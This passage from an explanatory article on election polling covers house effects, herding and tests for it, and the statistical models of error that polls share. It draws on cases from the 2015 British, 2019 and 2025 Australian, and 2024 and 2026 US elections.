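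Some firms also build their expectations about turnout into their models. AtlasIntel's chief executive, Andrei Roman, told Silver Bulletin that a main reason for his firm's good results in 2024 was that it expected turnout to favour Trump. He argued that weighting on past vote makes sense only if both parties' supporters will turn out about as much as before. By contrast, The Argument's *How our surveys work* explains that the magazine weights its polls to represent all registered voters, because it is more interested in their views on issues than in who will win. Its results therefore describe a different group of people from those of a likely-voter poll.

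### What to do with the undecided

YouGov's Kansas poll counted undecided people with the candidate they leaned towards, as many pollsters do. The Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds expanded support for Hong in Democratic primary* (2026) gives results with and without these leaners for its last survey before the Wisconsin primary, conducted July 22–27. Without leaners, Hong had 38 percent, Mandela Barnes 16 and Crowley 7. With them, the figures were 46, 21 and 11, and Hong's lead over Crowley grew from 31 points to 35.

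Marquette's poll had 34 percent undecided before counting leaners and 14 percent after. Barnes then left the race. Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll and also took part in the Florida experiment, pointed out in *Marquette Law Poll Memo* that Hong's 38 percent was close to her final 39.3 percent, and that the vast majority of late deciders chose Crowley. By his account, the poll's figure for Hong was about right before leaners were counted, and adding them made it less accurate.

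A pollster who wants no undecided voters in the final figures has to assign them to candidates by a rule. Suppose a poll has one candidate ahead 46 to 44 with 10 percent undecided. Splitting the undecided voters evenly leaves the lead at 2 points, and splitting them in proportion to existing support makes it 2.2. Splitting them two to one for the trailing candidate puts that candidate ahead by 1.3 points.

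Morris based his rule on 40 of State Navigate's repeat respondents who had been undecided in July and had chosen a candidate by August. Of these, 40 percent chose Crowley and 20 percent chose Hong. Dividing the remaining undecided voters the same way cut Hong's lead under his final weights from about 2 points to 0.1. With only 40 people, the split could easily have been 30 percent each, which would have left the lead unchanged.

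### Measuring a firm's steady lean

Each firm makes these choices in its own way and tends to repeat them, so its polls may lean consistently towards one party compared with other firms' polls. This lean is called the house effect. Analysts can estimate it without knowing the firm's methods, as long as the firm has published enough polls.

Analysts first compare each poll with other firms' polls of the same race at about the same time. In Kansas, AtlasIntel had Hamilton ahead by 7 points, which was 4.2 points more Democratic than the average of the other six polls (Hamilton +2.8). YouGov had Hamilton ahead by 1 point, which was 2.8 points more Republican than the average of the other six (Hamilton +3.8). Each gap includes chance error, so analysts average a firm's gaps over many races, where the chance errors mostly cancel and the firm's steady lean remains.

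Simple averages have a flaw, because the other firms have house effects too. If a firm happens to poll mostly in races where its rivals lean Republican, it will look Democratic even if it has no lean. Analysts get around this by estimating everything together, with a model of this form:

poll's margin = opinion in that race at that time + firm's house effect + chance error

The model finds the values that best fit all the polls at once. It also needs a fixed reference point, because adding a point to every house effect and subtracting a point from estimated opinion in every race would fit the polls equally well. Modelers usually make the house effects average zero.

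A firm with few polls can seem to lean by chance, so analysts commonly shrink the estimate of its house effect towards zero. Suppose house effects across the industry have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the chance error in a single poll's gap from the others has a standard deviation of 4 points. If a firm's 16 polls are on average 2 points more Democratic than its rivals' polls, the standard error of that average is 4/√16, or 1 point. The best estimate of the firm's house effect is then 2 × 2²/(2² + 1²), or 1.6 points. If the same average comes from only two polls, the standard error is 2.8 points and the estimate falls to about 0.7.

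If YouGov's and AtlasIntel's methods led to margins 4 points apart, and the gap between their polls in each race had a standard error of 3.9 points, an analyst would need about eight races that both firms polled to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The effect of a likely-voter screen is easier to isolate, because some pollsters publish results for both registered and likely voters from the same interviews. Any difference between the two results comes entirely from the screen. plusminus4 averages these differences and uses them to adjust polls that report only one result.

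House effects can change when firms change their methods. State Navigate changed its age, race, education and region targets between its July and August polls in Wisconsin, so an estimate of its lean based on earlier polls might no longer have applied. A house effect also measures how far a firm's polls are from other firms' polls, not from the election result. If most firms are 3 points too Democratic, a firm that leans 3 points Republican relative to them is accurate.

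## Why do polls sometimes agree more closely than chance allows?

Polls of the same race differ by chance, and house effects make them differ more, so the leads that pollsters publish should vary at least as much as sampling error alone would make them vary. If the leads in ten polls of 800 people in a tied race span 3 points instead of the usual 11, either the pollsters' methods have reduced chance error well below what the simple formula gives, or the pollsters have let other polls influence what they publish, which analysts call herding.

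After the polls missed the result of the 2015 British election, the industry's professional bodies set up an independent inquiry. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) lists several ways a pollster can herd. The pollster may adjust the weights or the turnout model until the result looks plausible, add interviews to a poll whose first results look odd, or leave the poll unpublished. None of this requires dishonesty. A pollster who rechecks the weights after a surprising result, but not after an ordinary one, will drift towards the consensus without meaning to.

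### Comparing the spread with what chance would produce

The gap between the highest and lowest poll depends on only two polls. A more careful test uses all of them and allows for their different sizes:

Q = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² / sᵢ²

Here mᵢ is a poll's lead, sᵢ is the standard error of that lead, and m̄ is the average lead, weighted toward the more precise polls. If only chance separates k polls, Q averages k − 1. House effects raise Q, and herding lowers it. For the seven Kansas polls, Q is about 10, compared with an expected 6, and chance would produce a value at least that high about one time in eight.

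A low Q means little if the standard errors are wrong, and weighting can change them a lot. In *Herding, or judgment?* (Princeton Election Consortium, 2024), the forecaster Sam Wang simulated an electorate of 45 percent Democratic leaners, 45 percent Republican leaners and 10 percent independents, who vote Democratic with probabilities of 90, 10 and 50 percent. Across 10,000 random samples, weighting each sample to match the electorate's mix of groups brought the results much closer together. For polls of 800 people in this electorate, weighting reduces the standard error of the lead from 3.5 points to 2.3.

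### The argument over the 2024 swing states

Four days before the 2024 presidential election, Nate Silver argued that pollsters in the seven swing states were herding. Hot Air (2024), a conservative commentary site, quoted his article at length. Silver counted near-ties, polls in which neither candidate led by more than 2.5 points. In an exactly tied race, a random poll of 400 people will show a near-tie only about 40 percent of the time, while a poll of 5,686, the largest in Silver's data, will show one almost 95 percent of the time. Given the sizes of the actual polls, Silver expected 55 percent of them to be near-ties.

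According to a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters*, 193 of the 249 polls with interviews in October, or 78 percent, were near-ties. Silver had expected 55 percent, or about 137 polls. He put the odds of so many near-ties at 1 in 9.5 trillion if the polls were independent. In Wisconsin, 33 of 36 polls were near-ties, and the odds of that were 1 in 2.8 million. Silver had also assumed that every state was exactly tied, which favored the pollsters because a real lead in any state would have made near-ties rarer.

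Silver singled out Redfield & Wilton, a British firm that polled all seven states and put both candidates on 47 or 48 percent in every one. In a tied race, a random poll of 800 people would show a gap of one point or less about one time in three, so seven such results in a row would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Silver thought the close race made herding especially tempting. A pollster who published a string of ties and one-point leads would match the average and avoid naming a winner.

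Silver's odds of one in trillions apply to simple random samples, and hardly any of these polls were simple random samples. If weighting had cut the standard error of the lead in a typical poll to 2.3 points, as in Wang's example, near-ties would make up about 72 percent of polls in tied states, or 180 of the 249. Chance would then produce 193 or more about one time in 25, which is only a little unusual. The best baseline is probably somewhere between these two, because not every firm weighted on party or past vote, some weights add chance error instead of removing it, and the states were not all tied.

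Pollsters disagreed about herding too. Mark Blumenthal told Silver Bulletin after the election that most well-known pollsters make judgments about how to design a survey, not about who is ahead, and that polls weighted on party or past vote agree with each other by design. Andrei Roman of AtlasIntel thought the pressure to herd was real, because a pollster who is wrong alone suffers far more than one who is wrong with everybody else. Both can be right, since Blumenthal's explanation accounts for much of the agreement but can't show whether a particular firm also adjusted its numbers.

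Other analysts, quoted in Political Wire's *There should be a broader range of poll results* (2024), warned that either cause could create an "illusion of certainty". They saw a significant chance that one candidate would sweep all the swing states, which Trump then did.

### A test for copying

AAPOR's task force on the 2024 polls (Pasek and colleagues) compared the spread of the polls with earlier elections instead of with a formula. In swing states with at least five presidential polls in the last two weeks, the standard deviation of the margins within each state averaged 2.3 points in 2024, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Random polls of about 1,850 people would produce a spread of 2.3 points, but the median poll in Silver's data had 800 respondents.

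The task force then looked for signs of copying. Its test relies on the fact that a pollster can see the polls that are already out but not the ones still to come. It works like this:

1. Take one poll and average the other polls of the same race released in the seven days before it.
2. Measure how far the poll's margin is from that average.
3. Do the same with the polls released in the seven days after it.
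4. Compare the two distances across all of a firm's polls.

If the polls published before a firm's poll average Harris +1 and those published after it average Harris +3, a result of Harris +1.5 is 0.5 points from the earlier average and 1.5 from the later one. A single poll like this doesn't show that earlier polls influenced the firm. But if the firm's polls are consistently closer to the earlier average, the polls it has already seen are probably influencing its results.

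Overall, the task force found no significant difference between the two distances. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones, and the results held up after allowing for house effects. That one result is weak evidence that the firm adjusted its polls to match others, since a test at the 5 percent level will flag about one in twenty firms that made no such adjustment.

But the test would miss a lot of herding. Suppose a firm moves every result halfway towards the average of the ten polls before it, while its rivals each interview 800 people and publish what they find. The firm's polls would be about 1.5 points from the earlier average and 1.7 points from the later one. An analyst would need about 200 of the firm's polls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference, and few firms publish that many in a campaign.

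The test can't detect herding if every firm herds to the same degree, however many polls there are. Each firm adjusts its poll towards earlier ones, but later polls are also adjusted towards it, so it resembles both groups equally. The test can only identify a firm that copies more than its rivals. It would also have difficulty detecting a pollster who steers towards a tie, because the averages before and after a poll were both close to a tie in most swing states.

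The task force's experiment with firms' raw interviews avoids these weaknesses. The samples' errors had about the same spread under common weights as under the firms' own. If the firms had adjusted their results to match one another, their own figures should have been closer together than those produced with common weights. The task force concluded that pollsters agreed because more of them were using voter files, weighting on party or past vote, and applying detailed likely-voter models. That is the best explanation for most of the narrowing, although a firm that had altered its results would have had good reason not to share its interviews.

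### Britain in 2015 and the poll that Survation kept back

The British inquiry ran a similar experiment nine years earlier and got the opposite result. The Conservatives won the 2015 election by 6.6 points, but the final polls from members of the British Polling Council had put them at most one point ahead. Sturgis and colleagues weighted each pollster's final interviews to the same targets for sex, age, region and 2010 vote. The results then ranged from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative lead, a much wider spread than in the published figures. The pollsters' individual choices had therefore brought their results closer together. The inquiry noted an innocent explanation, that each firm may have chosen the weights that best suited its own kind of sample.

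Sturgis and colleagues also checked whether the spread had narrowed as election day approached by more than the polls' growing samples could explain. They did not compare it with the spread of simple random samples, because British pollsters already weighted on past vote or party. After allowing for sample size, the variance of the Conservative lead was about half its early-campaign level by the day before the vote. With so few polls, though, the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

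Five of the nine pollsters changed their methods during the campaign, but those changes explained only a small part of the fall in spread. When the inquiry applied the early-campaign weights to the final interviews, the measure of spread rose by less than 10 percent, and it would have had to double to match the earlier level. The spread also narrowed only for the lead, which makes the headlines, and not for the individual parties' shares. The inquiry concluded that herding may have contributed to the agreement and that collusion was unlikely.

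Survation admitted to holding back a poll it conducted the day before the 2015 general election. It telephoned voters on landlines and mobiles and read out the names of the candidates in each person's constituency. Survation's *Evaluating the 2015 pre-election opinion polls* says that 31 callers did the interviews between 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. The poll had the Conservatives on 37 percent and Labour on 31, and the result in Great Britain was 37.8 to 31.2.

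Survation's founder, Damian Lyons Lowe, had told the *Daily Mirror* that the firm might share the poll as a check on its online polling. The day after the election, he admitted in *Snatching defeat from jaws of victory* (Lyons Lowe, 2015) that he had "chickened out" of publishing it because the result was so far from every other poll, including Survation's own. He released the tables and sent the raw data to the head of the British Polling Council, so there is little reason to doubt that the poll was real.

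The accuracy of Survation's unpublished poll, which had the Conservatives 6 points ahead, is weak evidence that its method was good. Lyons Lowe announced that this kind of telephone poll would now be Survation's "Gold Standard", but he would have had no reason to mention the poll after the election if it had put Labour 6 points ahead. The inquiry found no difference in accuracy between telephone and online polls in the final week, since both had Labour 0.2 points ahead on average. Publishing the poll would not have changed the averages much either. Adding it to nine polls with Labour 0.2 points ahead on average would have produced a Conservative lead of 0.4. But it would have given readers a sign that a result far from a tie was possible.

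Survation did publish an outlier in its final poll before the 2017 election. Smithson (2021), in *On the YouGov/Survation split the latter has a record of picking up*, recalled that it was the only published poll to point to the unexpected result. Smithson attributed the difference to Survation's turnout model, which did not discount Labour voters as heavily as its rivals' did.

### Australia's narrow band in 2019

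Australians rank the candidates on their ballots, so pollsters report a two-party share, which divides all the votes between Labor and the conservative Coalition according to which side each voter ranked higher. Before the 2019 election, every pollster had Labor ahead by about 51.5 to 48.5. The Coalition won by the same margin (Bonham, 2025, *2025 Federal Election Pollster Performance Review*).

The final estimates for the 2019 Australian election all fell within 1 point of each other, according to Armarium Interreta's *Causes of the 2019 Australian polling failure* (2021). Even four random polls of 2,000 people each would span about 2.3 points on average. The article explains how this can happen without anyone inventing numbers. A pollster has to assume how supporters of small parties will rank the two major parties, and several assumptions are defensible. If the first one gives an odd-looking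 result, the pollster can switch to another, and polls will end up closer together than they should.

Darren Pennay chaired a joint inquiry by the market research industry and the Statistical Society of Australia, and summarised its findings in The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure*. The polls had almost certainly included too many graduates, and most likely too many people with a strong interest in politics. Both groups lean towards Labor, and the pollsters' weights had not corrected for the excess. The panel found no convincing evidence of a late swing to the Coalition.

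The panel said only that it could not rule out herding, according to Mark the Ballot (2020), an Australian polling blog. The British inquiry had applied the same weights to every pollster's interviews, but this panel could not because the pollsters had not given it their raw data. The political scientist Simon Jackman told Crikey, an Australian news site, that herding is almost impossible to verify unless pollsters reveal it. Murray Goot, another political scientist, recounts that one pollster admitted after the election to withholding figures because they differed from everyone else's, but never said what the figures were (Goot, in *The polls*, a study of the 2025 election).

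Herding was probably not what made the 2019 polls wrong. Armarium Interreta points out that the 2016 polls were also suspiciously close together, yet they had no large shared error. Pollsters who herd towards an accurate average will be accurate, but if the average is wrong, herding hides the warning that a few polls with different results would have given.

In 2025 the final polls bunched together again, with ten pollsters putting Labor's two-party share between 51 and 53 percent. Labor won 55.2 percent. Given the sample sizes that Goot lists, Q would be expected to be 9 if only chance separated the polls, but it was 3.6. Chance alone would produce a Q that low about 6 times in 100. At least seven of the ten weighted on past vote, which would make a low figure less surprising. Goot thinks the pollsters were less likely to have copied each other than to have shared a belief that Labor could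 not win by much when voters were worried about the cost of living. But in the British inquiry's broad sense, a pollster who lets such a belief guide the choice of weights is also herding, towards an expected result instead of towards rival polls.

### What herding does to a pollster's record

Herding makes a firm look more accurate than its own interviews would. Suppose one pollster interviews 800 people at random and publishes the result, while another publishes the average of ten such polls by other firms. Both results include any error that all the polls share, but the average has much less chance error.

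| Error shared by all the polls | Honest poll's average miss | Copied poll's average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 points | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 points | 6.1 | 6.0 |

The copier does better in every row, and its advantage is largest when the other polls are good. Someone judging the two firms by average error would conclude that the copier had the better method, even though it contributed no information. For this reason some aggregators penalise apparent herding when they rate pollsters. Copying also makes polling averages less reliable than they appear. Ten independent polls of 800 people give an average lead with a standard error of 1.1 points. If five of the ten are copies, the standard error is about 1.6.

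A pollster that copies others will seldom be the most accurate, though, because its result is always near the middle. The Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini told Silver Bulletin that this gives some firms an incentive to publish outliers, which attract headlines and make the pollster look very good if they turn out to be right. Silver Bulletin expected the risk of publishing an outlier to deter pollsters more after Trump sued the pollster Ann Selzer over a poll of Iowa.

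Changing method late in a campaign can also improve a firm's record. According to Bonham (2022), the Australian pollster Roy Morgan changed how it calculated the two-party share shortly before the 2022 election. The old method used respondents' own rankings and put Labor on 56.5 percent, while the new one used the rankings from the previous election and put Labor on 53. Labor won 52.1 percent, so the switch cut the error from 4.4 points to 0.9, and anyone scoring only the final poll would see the smaller error. Bonham called the switch "method-herding" and thought the firm's stated reason made no sense, since respondents' own rankings should become more reliable as the vote approaches.

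If a firm publishes only the polls whose results look plausible, its accuracy record covers only part of its work. Pasek and colleagues make the same point about campaigns, which may release a poll only when it suits them. The British inquiry recommended that pollsters register each voting poll with the British Polling Council before interviews start, giving the planned sample size, dates and weighting targets. Outsiders could then count how many polls were never published and check whether the published ones used the planned weights.

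## Why do most polls of an election miss in the same direction?

Polls can miss in the same direction even when pollsters don't copy one another. Pasek and colleagues compared the polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign with the result in each of the seven swing states. The average poll was too favorable to Kamala Harris in every state, by between 0.6 points in Georgia and 3.3 in Arizona. At least 19 polls covered each state, so chance alone would usually have left the averages within about a point of the result, some too high and some too low. National polls were 2.5 points too Democratic on average. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so most of them wrongly had Harris ahead.

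Shared error is the part of the miss that most polls of an election have in common. Interviewing more people or averaging more polls doesn't reduce it.

### Splitting a poll's error into three parts

Nobody can tell from one poll how much of its error other polls share. *Survey Statistics* gives the example of an October 2012 poll of 609 people in Tennessee, which put the Republican presidential candidate at 63.4 percent of the two-party vote. He won 60.4 percent. The poll's standard error was 2 points, so the 3-point miss could easily be chance, but every poll in Tennessee could also have leaned the same way. Finding out requires comparing many polls of the same race with each other and with the result.

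Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did this for their 4,221 late polls of 608 state elections. They described each poll with three equations:

y ~ Normal(p, σ²)

logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

σ² = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Here y is the Republican's share of the two-party vote in the poll, v is that share in the result, n is the number of respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, and t is the time left until election day. The other terms, α, β and τ, each have one value per election, so they are the same for all polls of a race.

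In the first equation, a poll's result is a random draw from a bell curve centered on p, the share that polls of this race show on average. The second equation gives the distance between p and the true result. α is the shared error on election day, and βt lets that error grow or shrink steadily as the vote approaches. The equation uses the logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), to keep every share between 0 and 100 percent. In a close race, 0.04 on the logit scale is about 1 point of vote share.

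The third equation gives the spread of the polls around p. Its first term is the sampling variance of a simple random sample. The second, τ², is the excess variance from anything else that makes polls of the same race differ, including weighting and house effects.

Suppose a race ends in an exact tie and α is 0.08. Polls taken just before the vote will then center on 52 percent for the Republican. If each poll has 800 respondents and τ is 1.7 points, the standard deviation of the polls is 2.4 points, and ten of them will typically range from about 48 to 56 percent. Their average has a standard error of only 0.8 points, so an analyst can be fairly sure that chance didn't cause the whole 2-point gap between the average and the result.

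With only two polls, the analyst could be much less sure. The model therefore assumes that the shared errors of all the elections come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimate for a race with few polls towards the typical shared error. To check the method, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated random polls with no shared error. The model estimated the average shared error at 0.2 points, close to the true value of zero.

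The values for the real polls were much larger. All the figures below are for the two-party share, so the corresponding errors on the margin are twice as large.

| | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Elections | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Typical error of a poll | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Typical error from random sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
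| Average shared error, ignoring direction | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 95 percent intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |

The "typical error" is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared error. For all the polls together it was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins of error implied. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that presidential polls did better because turnout is easier to predict in those elections and because pollsters may spend more on the polls.

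### Why averaging stops helping

In an earlier draft of the paper, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues put the standard deviation of Senate polls of the same race at 2.6 points, which is 6.8 when squared. The total error is 3.7 points, or 13.7 when squared. The difference, 6.9, is the error that the polls share. So about half of the squared error in a Senate poll is shared, about 30 percent is ordinary sampling error and about 20 percent is excess variance.

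Averaging k polls divides the unshared half of their error variance by k but does not reduce the shared half.

| Polls in the average | Typical error on the margin | If the polls had no shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

An average of four polls is clearly better than a single poll, but adding more after ten hardly improves it. An aggregator who treats a hundred polls as independent will believe their average is accurate to within about half a point, when its typical error is about five points.

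Shared error has little effect on trends. If every poll of a race is 4 points too Republican in both September and October, the change they show between the two months is still right.

### What pollsters have in common

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues offer several reasons why separate firms make the same mistake. Firms look for respondents in similar places, so they miss the same people. They use similar rules to decide who will vote, so unexpected turnout skews their results in the same direction. They also correct for nonresponse in similar ways. If a trailing candidate's supporters lose interest in answering polls, as one study cited in the paper found, weighting on age and education won't make up for their absence. Respondents may also give every pollster the same false answer about an unpopular choice.

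Polling firms use similar methods, for example to identify likely voters. Of the 29 firms that told Pasek and colleagues they used a likely-voter model in 2024, 26 asked people how likely they were to vote and 18 used voting records.

Polls of different races in the same state also tend to miss in the same direction. The correlation between their errors was 0.50 for presidential and Senate races, 0.45 for Senate and governor's races, and 0.39 for governor's and presidential races. Unusually high turnout among one party's supporters would produce this pattern, because most of them vote for the party's candidates for every office.

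Average response rates fell from 36 percent in 1998 to 9 percent in 2012, yet the error that polls share showed no consistent trend over roughly the same years. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect that weighting corrected most of the error caused by falling response rates but did little about the harder problem of predicting turnout.

If voters change their minds late, every poll could also miss in the same direction without any pollster having made a mistake. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because polls taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as those taken a week before. In *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) objected that the βt term in Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' model allows only steady, straight-line change, so the model counts any other movement in opinion as polling error. Tierney and Volfovsky used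 a model in which opinion can vary from day to day and ends at the actual result. They estimated that earlier figures for shared error were about 10 percent too large for presidential races and 25 percent too large for Senate races. That would lower the Senate figure from 2.1 points to about 1.7, which is still nearly as large as the sampling error.

German polls also share errors, even though Germany has a different party system and different polling firms. Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, adapted the model to several parties and applied it to 5,240 national polls from the eight elections between 1994 and 2021. The average shared error on a party's vote was about 1.5 points, ranging from 0.9 for the Greens to 3.2 for the Christian Democrats. In 2005 every polling institute greatly overestimated the Christian Democrats, who still came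 first.

The variance of the German polls was on average 2.3 times what random sampling would give, so a realistic margin of error would be about one and a half times the usual one, even before allowing for shared error. House effects, the consistent differences between polling firms, were weak by comparison, and Selb and colleagues found no clear difference between interview methods. They attribute the shared error to similar methods across the industry, or possibly to herding, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

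Polls may be growing more alike. In a comment on *Survey Statistics*, a researcher said their team had applied the same approach to 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022 and found a trend toward "smaller but more uniform errors". The team's preprint, *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (2023), considers features such as mobilization, polarization and the choice of candidates that might explain why polls fail in some elections and not in others.

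### The direction changes

If polls missed in the same direction in every election, pollsters could subtract the error. Pasek and colleagues calculated the average signed error on the margin in presidential polls from the last two weeks of each campaign since 2000, where a positive error means the polls overstated the Democrat's margin.

| Election | Signed: national polls | Signed: state polls | Absolute: national polls | Absolute: state polls |
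|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 2004 | +1.4 | +1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | −1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +3.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | +2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Comparing the two national columns shows how much of the error the polls shared. In 2008 the average national poll missed by 2.2 points, but the misses fell on both sides of the result and canceled out almost exactly. In 2012 and 2024 the signed and absolute errors were nearly equal, so almost every poll must have missed on the same side.

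Across all offices, midterm polls were on average only 0.1 points too Democratic in 2018 and 0.6 points too Republican in 2022. These averages can be small even when polls of individual races are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The 2022 Senate polls, for example, missed by an average of 4.8 points in one direction or the other.

Polls were too Democratic in the last three presidential elections, all of which had Trump on the ballot. Pasek and colleagues say that runs like this have been rare and that it is unclear whether the cause is lasting. Three elections are limited evidence, because even if the direction of the miss were a coin toss each time, three in a row would match a quarter of the time.

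There is some direct evidence that the polls' errors have a common cause. In 2024 the polls had the Democratic share right on average and the Republican share 2.7 points too low. Pasek and colleagues take this as a sign that the polls included too few Republicans rather than too many Democrats, although undecided voters who moved to Trump at the end would produce the same pattern. Turnout also rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden, while most pollsters assumed that voters would be distributed across the country much as before.

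Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, looked for missing Trump voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 adults. The analysis uses an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error in a share = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered the survey, σ is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no answer (about 0.5 in a close race), and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and supporting the candidate. Chooi found that ρ was −0.0030 for Trump after allowing for turnout, while Meng had found −0.0045 for 2016.

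Even correlations this small can cause large errors. The survey reached 2,503 people in Pennsylvania, where about 7 million voted, and the square root of that ratio is about 53. A correlation of −0.003 would therefore understate Trump's share by 0.003 × 53 × 0.5, or about 8 points, before weighting, which removes much of the error. Chooi also showed that correcting the 2024 survey with the correlation from 2016 would have cut its typical error on Trump's share from 13 points to 5.

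A correction of that kind works only if the next error resembles past ones. Strength In Numbers (2026), Morris's newsletter, tested this in August by comparing the polls' lean in each election with their average lean over the previous four. A one-point Democratic lean in the past was associated with a Democratic lean of 0.57 points in the next election, but the standard error was 0.38, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Based on the past record, the 2002 polls should have been too Democratic, but they were about 2.5 points too Republican.

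### The 2026 miss

Before the 2026 midterms, many Democrats expected the polls to overstate their support again. Marc Novicoff wrote in The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026), that the Silver Bulletin average had the party 9 points ahead in the national House vote, but Democratic voters feared another "blue mirage".

In 2026 the polls missed in the other direction, underestimating Democrats. Ten days after the vote, Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reported that Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points, 5 more than the polls had shown. He also compared the result of each race with its polling average from the last three weeks. Democrats beat these averages by 3.2 points in races for governor and by 3.3 points in Senate and House races. Including the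 national House vote, they beat the averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. The miss was the fourth largest in Morris's data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. The polls understated Jon Ossoff in Georgia by almost 10 points, and the Democrats in Texas and North Carolina by about 9. In *The tortured pollsters department*, Garcia (2026) recalls ignoring the poll most favorable to the Democrat Roy Cooper in North Carolina, which had Cooper 15 points ahead. Cooper won by 19.5, a larger margin than any of the polls showed, so readers could not have found the right answer by choosing among them.

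Keeter, who used averages from three aggregators for 27 Senate and governors' races, also found that the polls got the direction of the election right but misjudged the size of the Democratic win. Morris calls 2026 the first election since 2012 in which polls underestimated Democrats overall, which conflicts with the slight Republican lean that Pasek and colleagues found for 2022. That lean averaged 0.6 points, which is small enough that a different choice of polls could reverse its sign.

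Shared error also explains how Democrats could win all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated toss-ups, as Stevenson noted. If each had been an independent coin toss, Democrats would have swept them one time in 64. If the polling errors in the six races had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, Democrats would have swept them one time in seven. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that correlation between the errors of presidential and Senate polls in the same state.

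### Turnout, nonresponse or past vote?

Morris blames likely-voter models for most of the 2026 miss. His evidence comes mainly from his own polls with Verasight, which weight all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes match the result, a 1.5-point Trump win. But the respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026, found nearly the same margin, about 5 points. So Morris's sample contained the right voters, and they had correctly identified themselves as people who would vote.

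They had also changed sides at about the right rate.

| How people voted in 2024 | Morris's last poll, definite voters: Democratic–Republican | The Voter Poll: Democratic–Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 97–2 | 97–2 |
| Trump | 9–89 | 7–91 |
| Did not vote | 70–22 | 71–25 |

The definite voters in his September and October polls favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected 14.

The Voter Poll's figures can be used to check whether turnout was a large enough factor. People who voted for Harris in 2024 favored Democrats by 95 points, and people who voted for Trump favored Republicans by 84. If the two groups had turned out in the same proportions as in 2024, Democrats would have led among them by about 4 points. In the actual electorate, Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5 points, which gives Democrats a 10-point lead among the two groups. People who had not voted in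 2024 favored Democrats by 46 points and would need to be about 11 percent of the electorate to bring the overall lead to 14.

A pollster who got all of this right but assumed that 2024 voters would turn out in the same proportions as the 2024 result would have shown Democrats ahead by about 9 points (0.89 × 4.2 + 0.11 × 46), as the polls did. The match is partly luck, since different firms made different assumptions, but the wrong mix of past voters was easily enough to cause the whole miss.

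Nonresponse is the obvious rival explanation, because it is widely thought to have caused the errors of 2016 and 2020. To explain the 2026 error, it would have to run the other way, with Democrats less likely to answer polls. But Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys, and also more enthusiastic about voting. Some pollsters may have treated the surplus of Democrats in their samples purely as a response problem and weighted it away, when part of it reflected real differences in who would vote.

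Morris acknowledges that his test can't exclude every form of nonresponse. Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats might have been less willing to answer polls than those who stayed loyal, and matching on past vote would not detect that. In that case his last poll should have found too few switchers, but it found slightly too many, which is some evidence against this explanation. But this is one firm's sample, and both his poll and the Voter Poll rely on people remembering their 2024 vote correctly. Morris also has a stake in the answer, because he is a pollster who weights on past vote.

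Weighting on past vote may also contribute to the shared miss. Morris warned in September that polls might be underestimating Democrats because of how pollsters were making their samples politically representative. Morris and Nir (2026) nevertheless defend the practice in the podcast episode *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* and put most of the blame on likely-voter screens. The two positions are consistent if the problem depends on which group the pollster weights. A pollster who matches all adults to the 2024 result and then estimates which of them will vote can still find higher turnout on one side. Matching only likely voters to that result assumes that the electorate will be the same as in 2024, which is the assumption that gives a 9-point lead.

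Models that rely on people's voting history make a similar mistake in a different way. Morris and Nir point to a surge of new and infrequent voters, and a model based on past turnout gives such people a low chance of voting. Morris found that the models that relied most on past voting seemed to be the most wrong. On the evidence so far, turnout is the best explanation for most of the miss, but a thorough comparison of many firms' raw interviews, like the one Pasek and colleagues made for 2024, could still change that.

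### What shared error does to rankings

A firm's average error over many races has two main parts, because the chance errors mostly cancel:

firm's signed error ≈ shared error + firm's house effect

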